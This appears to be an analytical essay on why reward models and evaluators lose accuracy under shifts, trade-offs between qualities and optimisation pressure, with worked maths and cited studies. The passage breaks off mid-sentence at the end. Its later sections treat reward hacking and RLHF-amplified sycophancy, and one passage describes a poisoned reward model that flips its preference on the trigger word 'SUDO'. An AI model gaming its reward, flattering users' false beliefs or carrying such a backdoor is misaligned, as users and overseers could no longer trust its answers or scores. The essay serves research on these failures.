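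A cue also becomes weaker when it no longer differs between the answers being compared. In the matched-style comparisons of Wang and colleagues, style could neither help nor mislead the model, so it had to rely on other cues. Its accuracy was 70.6%, well above chance but well below the 87.6% it reached when style favoured the right answer. Evaluators can lose nearly all their useful cues when the subject changes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that reward models trained only on maths comparisons were close to chance in other domains, which makes their error there random rather than systematic.

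### When the mix of cases changes

In the three-cue example, the rules disagree only when the first cue opposes the other two, which happens in 18% of pairs. Take-the-best follows the first cue and is right in 53% of these disagreements (9.6% of all pairs). Tallying follows the other two and is right in 47% (8.4% of all pairs). If a shift left only these pairs, take-the-best would be barely better than chance and tallying slightly worse than chance.

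An evaluator that picks the likelier option for every combination of cues cannot fall below 50% accuracy just because some combinations become more common. It can do worse than chance only if it already makes the wrong choice for some combination, or if its cues fail to distinguish different kinds of case within a combination.

Refusals are a real example of the second problem. The safety questions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark include 284 harmful requests, where refusing is correct, and 157 harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where refusing is wrong. A rule that always preferred the refusal would be right on 64% of the questions. If the proportions were reversed, it would be right on 36%, even though the correct answer to each question would not change.

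Some benchmarks contain only one side of this pattern. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in each of six groups of RewardBench 2 tasks. In the safety group, an apologetic refusal always marked the preferred answer. In the Focus group, length and formatting mostly marked the rejected answer. In a third group, longer answers were more likely to be preferred.

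The most informative cue therefore differs between kinds of task, as does whether longer responses tend to be better or worse. An evaluator that used cues in a fixed order would become less accurate when moved between groups, and one that always favoured length could become systematically wrong in the Focus group. The search measured the benchmark without testing a reward model, so it supports the premise of these predictions, but the errors themselves remain untested.

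Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction by reweighting their training pairs, which changed how much each kind of pair counted. Accuracy collapsed on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and they traced most of the collapse to a small class of training pairs, which an ablation confirmed. Changing the mix of cases can therefore ruin an evaluation in one area while overall accuracy stays about the same. However, their experiment changed the mix in training, whereas a shift usually changes it in use, so it only partly tests the prediction.

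### When cues fail together or the criterion changes

Nested errors lowered tallying's accuracy by nine percentage points even though every cue stayed as accurate as before. Other patterns of error can change its accuracy more. With validities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, tallying can be anywhere from 55% to 100% accurate, depending only on which cues err together. It is 100% accurate if no two cues ever err on the same pair. It is 55% accurate if the errors always come two at a time, which is the worst case because it takes two wrong cues to outvote the third.

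With weaker cues, the same change can cause systematic error. Take three cues that are each right in 60% of pairs. If they err independently, tallying is right in 65%. Now suppose that all three are right in 40% of pairs and only one is right in the other 60%, with each cue being the right one equally often. Each cue is still right in 60% of pairs, but tallying is right in only 40%.

A real shift would rarely produce this contrived arrangement so neatly, but it could produce a milder version. For example, length, list formatting and jargon might be fairly independent in answers by many human writers, but appear together in the answers of a chatbot that has learned one polished style. *Reward Bias Substitution* gathers evidence that reward models typically rely on several such correlated features, each carrying some information about quality. To test the effect of correlation alone, researchers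 would have to change how often the cues fail together while holding each cue's validity fixed.

A change in the criterion can make an evaluation systematically wrong even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to prefer refusals when users ask about picking locks, then decides that hobbyists should get an answer. The questions, the answers and their features are the same, but the answer that used to be worse is now better. If the model followed the old policy on 90% of these questions, it is now right on 10% of them. The more accurately it learned the old criterion, the more often it is now wrong on these questions, and spreading its weight over more cues would not help. Its accuracy on all other questions is unchanged. This prediction is untested for reward models. A change in the rewards has the same effect on a value function, whose criterion is future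 reward.

### Features that never varied in training

Training on pairs of answers cannot set the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. In a linear reward model, each comparison changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ on that feature, so if they never differ, the weight stays where it started. If answers later begin to differ on the feature, its effect depends on that starting value, which in a neural network comes largely from earlier training on text.

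Meaningless text is an extreme example, since people rarely compare gibberish with real answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that a reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 gave to three kinds of text.

| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 |
| Random strings | −3.42 |
| Gibberish found by searching for high scores | 43.78 |

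All 800 strings found by the search scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same question, but none of the random strings did. The model was systematically wrong about unfamiliar text that the researchers selected for its score, even though it handled randomly drawn text correctly. Its behaviour on typical unfamiliar cases did not predict its behaviour on selected ones, which is one reason training a system to score well is a special kind of shift.

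An attacker can also make a reward model respond to a feature that is absent from ordinary data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests this with models trained on poisoned data. In one example, the model correctly prefers California to Georgia as the state that produces the most peaches, but reverses its preference when the question contains the word "SUDO". A test set without that word would not reveal the problem.

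### Why equally accurate models can disagree

Features can also vary in training without giving the learner enough information to tell them apart. Suppose that two cues agree in every training pair, so that d₁ = d₂ = d. A linear reward model then sees only

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = (w₁ + w₂)d.

The weights (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, −1) each add up to 2, so they give identical predictions on all the training data. On a new pair where the first cue favours A and the second favours B, the first set of weights scores A higher by 2 points, the second gives a tie, the third scores B higher by 2, and the fourth scores A higher by 4.

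Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Several models are equally accurate on the training data, so which one the learner finds depends on something else, such as the starting weights, the form of the model or a penalty on large weights. The network that gave a reward when no goal block was visible is an example, because its rule and the true one produced the same results throughout the training game.

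Razin and colleagues compared two nearly identical kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer to a language model. An implicit one instead scores an answer by how much training has increased the answer's probability under the language model. The researchers trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and objective. The questions asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses were four handwritten sentences expressing agreement.

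| Responses | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 100% | 2% |

A score of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned something consistently wrong for the paraphrases. Razin and colleagues attribute this failure to how each kind of model learns. Training an explicit model changes scores mainly according to the model's internal representation of an answer, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Training an implicit model depends more on the exact words, and raising the score of one sentence can lower the score of another that means the same thing.

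The test used only eight short responses, so the gap is probably much larger than it would be in practice. In broader tests, the explicit models were usually more accurate than the implicit ones on paraphrased or translated answers, though their accuracy also fell. When the subject changed from general chat to maths or code, the implicit models did as well or better. Which kind of model is more reliable depends on the type of shift, as it does for take-the-best and tallying.

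Reward models that judge answers about images can similarly either compare the answer with the image or look for cues in the text alone. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested the text-only strategy by training models without the images. These models still did remarkably well, even on test sets balanced so that right and wrong answers had the same length. In one data set, answers with descriptions irrelevant to the question tended to be wrong. A model that has learned this pattern can appear to understand images until someone slightly changes the text.

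Accuracy on familiar data is a poor basis for choosing a reward model for a new environment. Wu and colleagues tested this on seven leading reward models that score answers directly. The most accurate model on the original benchmark lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. This result supports the prediction that models with similar accuracy before a shift can differ widely after it.

Independent training runs can also produce different scores from the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares ten reward models built on the same frozen language model, with only their scoring parts trained. Scores for the same answer had an average variance between models above 4 on each of four groups of test questions. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than their zero points. The variance does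 not measure how often the models would choose different answers, because a gap can change size without changing sign.

Copies of a model disagree less about cues that the training data clearly favour. Wang and colleagues trained five copies that differed only in their random seeds, and all five learned the preference for elaborate style. Their accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points where style favoured the wrong answer and 0.3 where it favoured the right one. Another copy trained in the same way would very probably have made the same systematic error.

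## Why are fast evaluations less accurate when good qualities conflict?

An evaluator can become less accurate when options with more of one good quality have less of another, even if every quality it rewards is still worth having. For example, a legal answer that covers every exception is harder to follow, and an answer that corrects the user is less pleasant to read than one that agrees.

In a friendly environment, the most valid cues are positively correlated, so an option that is good in one respect tends to be good in others, while in an unfriendly one, desirable cues are negatively correlated. Shanteau and Thomas (2000) drew this contrast in *Fast and frugal heuristics*, a reply to Todd and Gigerenzer, and objected that the successes of simple rules came from friendly environments, mostly with two options and yes-or-no cues.

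### Three simulated environments

Shanteau and Thomas simulated 5,000 choices in each of three environments. Each choice had three options, and each option was described by two continuous cues. An option's true value was a weighted sum of its cues, and the results are averages over five pairs of weights, from 50/50 to 90/10. Accuracy is the share of choices in which a rule picked the option with the highest true value, so guessing would score 0.33.

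| Correlation between the cues | One cue | Equal weights | Rank-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (friendly) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| −0.75 (unfriendly) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The one-cue rule uses only the more important cue. Rank-based weights reflect the order of the cues' importance but not how much they differ in importance. With two cues, the first counts twice as much as the second.

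Equal weighting lost the most accuracy, 23 percentage points, compared with 14 for the one-cue rule and 12 for rank-based weights. Its average includes the case where the true weights are 50/50 and equal weights are exactly right, so its accuracy in the unfriendly environment must have averaged only about 0.63 across the other four pairs of weights.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose that there are two options and the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3. For normally distributed cues, a rule whose score has a correlation of ρ with true value picks the better option with probability

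½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

This gives the following accuracies.

| Rule | Friendly | Neutral | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More important cue only | 93% | 87% | 87% |
| Equal weights | 95% | 88% | 74% |
| Less important cue only | 84% | 63% | 36% |

In the unfriendly environment, the option with more of the less important cue is usually worse. Having more of this cue still makes an option better, but options with a lot of it tend to have little of the more important cue. The less important cue therefore has a negative covariance with true value (0.3 − 0.7 × 0.75 = −0.225). The one-cue rule ignores it, while equal weighting gives it as much weight as the more important cue.

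A cue's validity can therefore fall below one half without any change in what people value. In this example, the second quality keeps its weight of 0.3 throughout, and users would truthfully tell a developer who asked that they still cared about it. This differs from the case where chatbots pad their answers, because there extra length stops being worth anything.

Hogarth and Karelaia's 2004 formula, in which a higher correlation between cues made equal weighting worse, doesn't contradict these results because it fixes how well each cue predicts the criterion. Shanteau and Thomas instead fixed the weights, so changing the correlation between cues also changed how well each one predicted true value. Fixed weights better model a shift in which users' priorities stay the same but the answers change.

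Trade-offs also expose errors in learned weights. Friendly training data show little about how much more one cue matters than another, because the two cues rarely disagree. The variance of the difference between them is 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5 in the friendly environment and 3.5 in the unfriendly one. With the same number of cases and the same noise, a regression's estimate of the gap between the two weights would have a standard error about 2.6 times as large in the friendly environment. An evaluator trained on friendly data and then used in the unfriendly environment therefore depends on the gap it learned least about.

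Trade-offs also bring options closer together in value. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the standard deviation of true value is 0.95 in the friendly environment and 0.51 in the unfriendly one. If an evaluator has the right weights but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, it picks the better of two options about 85% of the time in the friendly environment and about 75% in the unfriendly one.

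In other simulations, Shanteau and Thomas found that the one-cue rule generally got worse as trade-offs became steeper and as the number of important cues or options grew. In some unfriendly environments it did worse than guessing. For example, suppose the first of four cues has a weight of 0.4, the others have weights of 0.2 each, and the first has a correlation of −0.75 with each of the others. Its covariance with true value is then 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 × 0.75 = −0.05, so relying on the most important cue would produce a small systematic error.

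### How filtering creates trade-offs

A friendly set of options can become unfriendly when someone removes the plainly inferior ones. Here are six invented answers, scored out of ten.

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Dominated by another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | No |
| B | 8 | 8 | No |
| C | 6 | 9 | No |
| D | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| E | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| F | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Across all six, accuracy and warmth have a correlation of 0.68. Among A, B and C, the correlation is −0.93.

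With two cues and no ties, this reversal is unavoidable. None of the remaining options dominates another, so in any pair, one option is better on the first cue and the other is better on the second. Sorting the options from best to worst on one cue therefore sorts them from worst to best on the other.

Shanteau and Thomas report that McClelland proved a more general result in 1978, that cues are necessarily negatively correlated among options that do not dominate one another. With more than two cues, this cannot hold for every pair of cues, and it does not always hold even for the average correlation. For example, if four cues rise together from one option to the next while a fifth falls, no option dominates another, but six of the ten correlations between cues are +1 and four are −1, so the average is +0.2.

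There is also a limit in the other direction. If k cues each have a variance of 1 and their average correlation is c, the variance of their sum is k + k(k − 1)c. A variance cannot be negative, so

c ≥ −1 / (k − 1).

The lowest possible average correlation between cues is −1 for two cues, −0.5 for three and −0.1 for eleven. With many cues, conflict must therefore be mild on average, although a few cues can still conflict strongly. At the limit, the standardized cues have the same sum for every option, so equal weighting could not tell the options apart.

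Some filters create no conflict between qualities. Suppose two qualities are independent, like the numbers on two dice. If we keep only the rolls with at least a four on each die, the numbers remain uncorrelated. But if we keep only the rolls that total nine or more, the correlation is −0.5, because a low number can reach that total only when paired with a high one. Setting a minimum for each quality is therefore less likely to create trade-offs than setting a minimum for overall quality.

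The same distinction applies to better AI models. Making all of a chatbot's answers more accurate and more pleasant by the same amount would not change the correlation between the two qualities. Trade-offs become more common if the chatbot stops producing answers that are poor in every respect, or if developers discard such answers before comparing the rest. The remaining choices may then be between accurate and pleasant answers, or between helpful and cautious ones.

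### More than two options

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *Regions of rationality*, tested eleven rules on choices among two, three and four options from 20 simulated populations. Other things being equal, adding a third option lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, depending on the rule, and adding a fourth lowered it by another 6 to 9. Most of this decline is expected, because guessing also becomes less accurate with more options, by 17 points and then by 8.

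More options also make it harder to choose by dominance. With three options and continuous cues, a rule that picked an option only if it dominated the others left 81% of choices to guessing.

The choice of rule mattered more when cues were less correlated. Among five of the rules, pairs picked the same option in 66% of cases on average when the cues were moderately to highly correlated, and in 62% or 57% when the cues had little or no correlation. In real data, the best simple rule differed from task to task. Using one cue worked well for ranking golfers, and weighting cues equally worked well for economics PhD programmes. For digital cameras, whose cues were only weakly correlated, the best rule was a version of take-the-best that eliminates options one cue at a time.

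None of the simulated populations was strongly unfriendly, and Hogarth and Karelaia note that the results would change if someone removed the options most likely to dominate or be dominated. They also counted every wrong choice equally, however small the loss. In trade-offs, options that are close in value are harder to rank, but choosing the wrong one loses less value. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a simulation by Fasolo, McClelland and Todd in which a single cue captured at least 90% of total value when the cues differed in importance. Average losses can therefore be small even when accuracy on trade-offs is low, unless the neglected quality is something like safety, where a single bad choice can cause a very large loss.

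### Trade-offs in the training labels

The people who compare answers for training also find trade-offs difficult. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, measure how easy two options are to compare by dividing the difference in their total value by the sum of their differences on each feature, ignoring signs:

|w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ| / (|w₁d₁| + |w₂d₂| + … + |wₙdₙ|).

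The ratio is 1 when one option dominates. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the ratio for the two answers in the first invented example is (3 − 1 − 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.2. In an experiment with goods whose value depended on several features, people chose the worse option more than four times as often at the lowest ratios as at the highest.

Their model predicts that choices between two options are noisy but still favour the better one, while choices among more options are biased. Suppose that a rater cannot decide between an accurate answer and a warm one, and a developer adds a slightly worse copy of the warm one. The warm answer now looks better because it clearly beats the copy, so the rater becomes more likely to choose it. A reward model could average out the noise in many two-way comparisons, but it would learn a consistent bias from rankings of several answers. The experiments involved goods,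 lotteries and delayed payments, so it remains untested whether raters of chatbot answers show this bias strongly enough to affect a reward model.

Good qualities may rarely conflict directly in ordinary comparisons. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between medical answers with their own safety ratings of the same answers. The preferred answer was rated lower for harmlessness in 4.0% of about 5,200 votes, and lower for accuracy in 2.1%. It was rated no higher for harmlessness in 46.0% of votes and no higher for accuracy in 39.0%, so rated safety often could not explain the choice. A reward model trained on such votes would have few examples in which a safer answer competed with a more appealing one, and could learn little about how much weight to give safety.

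Scores for images also suggest a mildly friendly environment. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports correlations of 0.41 to 0.46 among three automatic scores that measure related but distinct aspects of image quality.

### How reward models handle conflict

The most direct measurements come from Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*. They had people judge pairs of answers to questions about images, separately on up to five criteria such as factual accuracy, clarity and completeness, and then asked 25 AI models to make the same judgements. When two criteria favoured different answers, they counted the conflict as resolved only if the model judged both criteria correctly. Flipping a coin for each criterion would resolve 25% of conflicts.

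| AI judge | Conflicts resolved, open-ended tasks | Conflicts resolved, reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.9% | 55.2% |
| o4-mini | 43.1% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 25.6% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 8.4% | 13.2% |

The best models' low scores do not show that conflict itself made them less accurate. On reasoning tasks, o4-mini got 81% of individual judgements right. If its errors on two criteria were independent, it would get both right about 65% of the time, which almost exactly matches its actual score.

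UnifiedReward, a judge trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has a different problem. When criteria conflicted on open-ended tasks, it chose different answers for opposing criteria in only 16.5% of cases, compared with 36.1% for the original model. In the other cases, it chose the same answer on both sides of every conflict, so it resolved none of them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on overall preferences does not teach a judge to separate criteria. The evidence for this is mixed, because R1-Reward, another judge trained from the same model, separated them more often than the original on open-ended tasks (45.6%) but slightly less often on reasoning tasks.

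The benchmark also exaggerates the difficulty, because Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs on which three strong AI judges agreed about overall quality and mostly kept pairs with conflicting criteria. It does not measure whether a judge that recognises a conflict gives each side the right weight.

Conflict between style and correctness is easier to study because one answer is objectively right. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a much smaller gap on the benchmark where misleading style lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' reward model by 45 percentage points. Its 8-billion-weight model, built on Qwen3, scored 91.9% when style favoured the right answer and 70.1% when it favoured the wrong one, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 36 points for a 0.6-billion-weight version. The developers trained on 26 million selected comparisons, and the results suggest that better data and larger models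 can remove much of the error.

### Pairs of strong answers

If trade-offs become more common as answers improve, reward models should be less accurate on pairs of strong answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test of this in *Chasing the Tail*. They scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3, so each rubric is a linear rule with binary cues. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also chose the better answer in each pair, and its choices served as the standard of quality.

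| Rubric | Pairs from a weaker model | Pairs from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 66.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined using four pairs of very good answers | 68.9% | 49.2% |

The researchers counted ties as errors, so the score of 40.3% does not mean that the rubric usually preferred the worse answer. Two strong answers can easily tie by meeting the same criteria. Refining the rubric added criteria that separated such answers, and it helped more than three times as much on the stronger pairs as on the weaker ones. The stronger pairs may have been harder because of trade-offs, because the answers were nearly equal in quality, or because the original criteria were too coarse. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

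Ordinary reward models rarely produce ties, but that can hide the same problem. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, a question with several equally correct answers. One Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. A reward model still ranks two equally good answers, so something other than quality has to decide the order.

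Results on RewardBench fit the same pattern. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 16 evaluators, all of which were less accurate on the benchmark's subtle chat comparisons than on its ordinary ones. The eight that scored above 96% on the ordinary comparisons scored between 60.5% and 76.8% on the subtle ones. All five that exceeded 80% on the subtle comparisons scored below 92% on the ordinary ones. These five include both versions of the paper's own model, which lists the differences between two answers and decides which matter before choosing. Some features that help evaluators with ordinary comparisons may therefore mislead them on subtle ones, although the evaluators also differ in size, age and training.

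A reward model should become less accurate once the plainly worse, or dominated, answers are gone, even if users' priorities stay the same. This prediction is only partly tested. Accuracy does fall on pairs where the difference is subtle or both answers are strong, but no experiment has removed dominated answers from a set and measured the effect on a fixed reward model. If the qualities differ in importance, reward models that weight them almost equally should lose the most accuracy, but no one has tested this. Researchers could do so by having people rate a large set of answers on several qualities, removing the dominated ones, and comparing reward models that were equally accurate before the removal.

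How much a conflict reduces accuracy also depends on how the criterion resolves it. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) labels training pairs with a lexicographic rule. When the source material can answer the question, two responses are compared on whether they attempt an answer, then on faithfulness to the source, correctness and completeness, in that order, and the first difference decides. An unfaithful answer therefore loses to a faithful one, however complete it is. Under that standard, an evaluator that decides by the first difference makes no errors on trade-offs, while one that weights the qualities equally can prefer the unfaithful answer.

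## What happens to an evaluation when a system is trained to score well on it?

Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores changes the answers the reward model then scores. Features that raise the score become more common, whether or not they make answers better. A change of topic or users might expose an evaluator's errors by chance, but training favors answers that the evaluator overrates.

### Training as reweighting

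Developers want higher scores without losing the other things a model does well, so they usually penalise it for moving away from its base policy, which is its distribution of behaviour before this training. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

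average score − (1/β) × KL divergence.

Here β sets the optimisation pressure. The larger it is, the less the penalty counts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, starts from the known solution to this problem. For each question, the best policy gives answer y with probability

new(y) = base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the score and Z is the average of exp(β × r) under the base policy. One can check this by solving the equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective. For any candidate policy, the objective then equals log Z minus the KL divergence between the candidate and the solution, all divided by β. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so no other policy does better.

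Now let g be 1 for answers that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest, and write w for the weight exp(β × r). With E for an average under the base policy, the behaviour's new frequency is E[gw] / E[w], and its old frequency was E[g]. Subtracting gives

change in frequency = (E[gw] − E[g]E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w].

A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive under the base policy. The formula has no term for how good the behaviour is. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, so it is a better guide to the direction of training than to its exact result.

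Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing earns a score of 1 while correcting the user earns 0. The weights are then e^β and 1, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. At β = 1 the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, which means the chatbot agrees in about 40% of its answers.

| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 2 |
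|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |

The same reward has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. A reward model's effect therefore also depends on the chatbot, so a developer can't determine it from the scores alone.

The formula also predicts how training changes a feature's frequency, though this prediction is untested. A lone cue of validity v gets a weight of log(v / (1 − v)), so training multiplies the odds of the feature by (v / (1 − v))^β. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, structure has a validity of 0.655 and jargon 0.544. If each feature starts in 20% of answers and is independent of everything else that affects the score, then at β = 2 structure rises to 47% and jargon to 26%. At β = 10, even jargon reaches 59%.

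### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without any training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Let U(y) be the share of base-policy answers that score no higher than y. An answer wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Leaving ties aside, selection therefore multiplies the answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), and

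change in frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

A planner that generates N plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value follows the same arithmetic.

In best-of-N selection, N takes the place of β, but only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny bias can do as much damage as a large one if nothing else separates the answers. In the example, selection returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N answers agrees, which has probability 1 − 0.8^N. That is 36% for two answers, 59% for four and 83% for eight. These figures would be the same if agreement earned 0.1 instead of 1, whereas KL-regularised training at β = 2 would then raise agreement only to 23%.

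### How often agreement scores higher

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and suggests that it can. A language model answered each prompt 64 times with instructions to support the user and 64 times with instructions to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all 128 answers.

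On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score under each of three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 to 7 billion weights. The models favoured the correction on most prompts, though some of the gap in scores may reflect tone.

The researchers next split the prompts by the direction of this gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. Larger N made agreement more frequent where the gap favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction, as predicted. Because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, the test supports the mechanism but does not show how far deployed chatbots have drifted. The evidence for training itself is thinner, since it comes from one model that agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before.

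Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the raters' preferences. If a Bradley-Terry reward model fits those preferences perfectly, the difference in average score between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. The average log-odds can favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction with probability 0.6, while the other 10% win with probability 0.01. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the average score slightly favours correction.

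They also make the untested conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief.

### When a few answers score very highly

The gap in average scores determines the direction of change only under weak optimisation. As β grows, the weight exp(β × r) is increasingly concentrated on the highest-scoring answers, and a few of them can determine the outcome.

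In a modified version of the example, correcting answers always score 1. Agreeing answers usually score 0, but one in a hundred scores 3, perhaps because it adds lavish praise. The base policy still agrees 20% of the time, so the answers that score 3 make up 0.2% of the total.

| β | Answers that agree with the false belief | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 |
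| 2 | 15% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.99 |
| 4 | 88% | 2.76 |

Mild training halves the rate of agreement, but strong training more than quadruples it. At β = 4, a praising answer gets about 3,000 times the weight of a correcting one, which easily makes up for its being 400 times rarer. Best-of-N behaves the same way. The best of four answers agrees with the user about 1% of the time, and the best of a thousand agrees 86% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen, using an example where the rare high scores belong to correcting answers, so strong training reduces agreement instead.

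A developer who stopped at β = 1 would see agreement falling and the score rising, and could reasonably expect more of the same.

### Goodhart's law and the 2022 measurements

In the table, the share of answers that correct the user climbs from 80% to 90% and then falls to 12%, while the average score rises throughout. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The adage goes back to Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy.

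The reweighting formula says when the turn comes. If q is an answer's true quality, the rate at which average quality changes as β increases is

Cov(q, r), taken over the answers that the current policy gives.

Quality improves as long as better answers still tend to score higher among those the chatbot now writes. It declines once that relation reverses, at about β = 1.3 in the example. The reward model is still the same, but the population of answers has changed. In the terms of ecological rationality, this change has reversed the direction of a cue, the reward model's score. Similarly, filtering options by their total quality can make two good qualities negatively correlated among the options that remain.

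The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

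best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = a / (2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks when the best answer is chosen from about 150. It returns to its starting level when the best is chosen from about 24 million, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

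Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better answers and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but overoptimised by about the same amount. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training earlier and did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

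The experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. The chatbots were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers expected that the formulas might break down for models that can.

### Why quality falls

Random error alone does not explain the decline. Suppose that score equals quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average, an increase in quality of

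Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality falls short of the score, but it never goes down.

They attribute the decline mostly to answers moving outside the reward model's training range. For example, longer answers might always be better within that range but no better beyond it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise explains that strong optimisation moves answers into regions that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The decline can also occur without unfamiliar answers, because adding a feature that predicts quality need not improve an answer, as with padding. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small worked example in which training lowers the true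 rate of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

More recent theory concentrates on extreme values. It treats the score as quality plus error, and the effect of optimisation depends on which of the two produces the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the results: optimisation remains useful when quality has the heavier tail, so that very high scores come mostly from very good answers. As the tail of the error becomes relatively heavier, further optimisation first stops helping and can then do harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the usual assumption that error is independent of quality. They find that dependence does not change the type of result when both tails are light, and they construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which overoptimisation occurs.

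Heavy tails can also make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose that a fraction exp(−√t) of base-policy answers score above t. Moving 1% of the probability onto answers that score above 10,000 produces a divergence of about 0.94 and adds at least 100 or so to the average score. Moving only 0.1% onto answers above 1,000,000 produces a divergence of about 0.99 and adds around 1,000. The average score can be raised indefinitely in this way while the divergence stays below 1, and nothing guarantees that any of these answers is good. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) calls this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", following earlier work by Kwa and colleagues. Giving the reward model a maximum score limits the failure, but if the maximum is high, the average score can still rise a lot without the answers improving.

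### What newer work has changed

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the improvement over the base policy is at most

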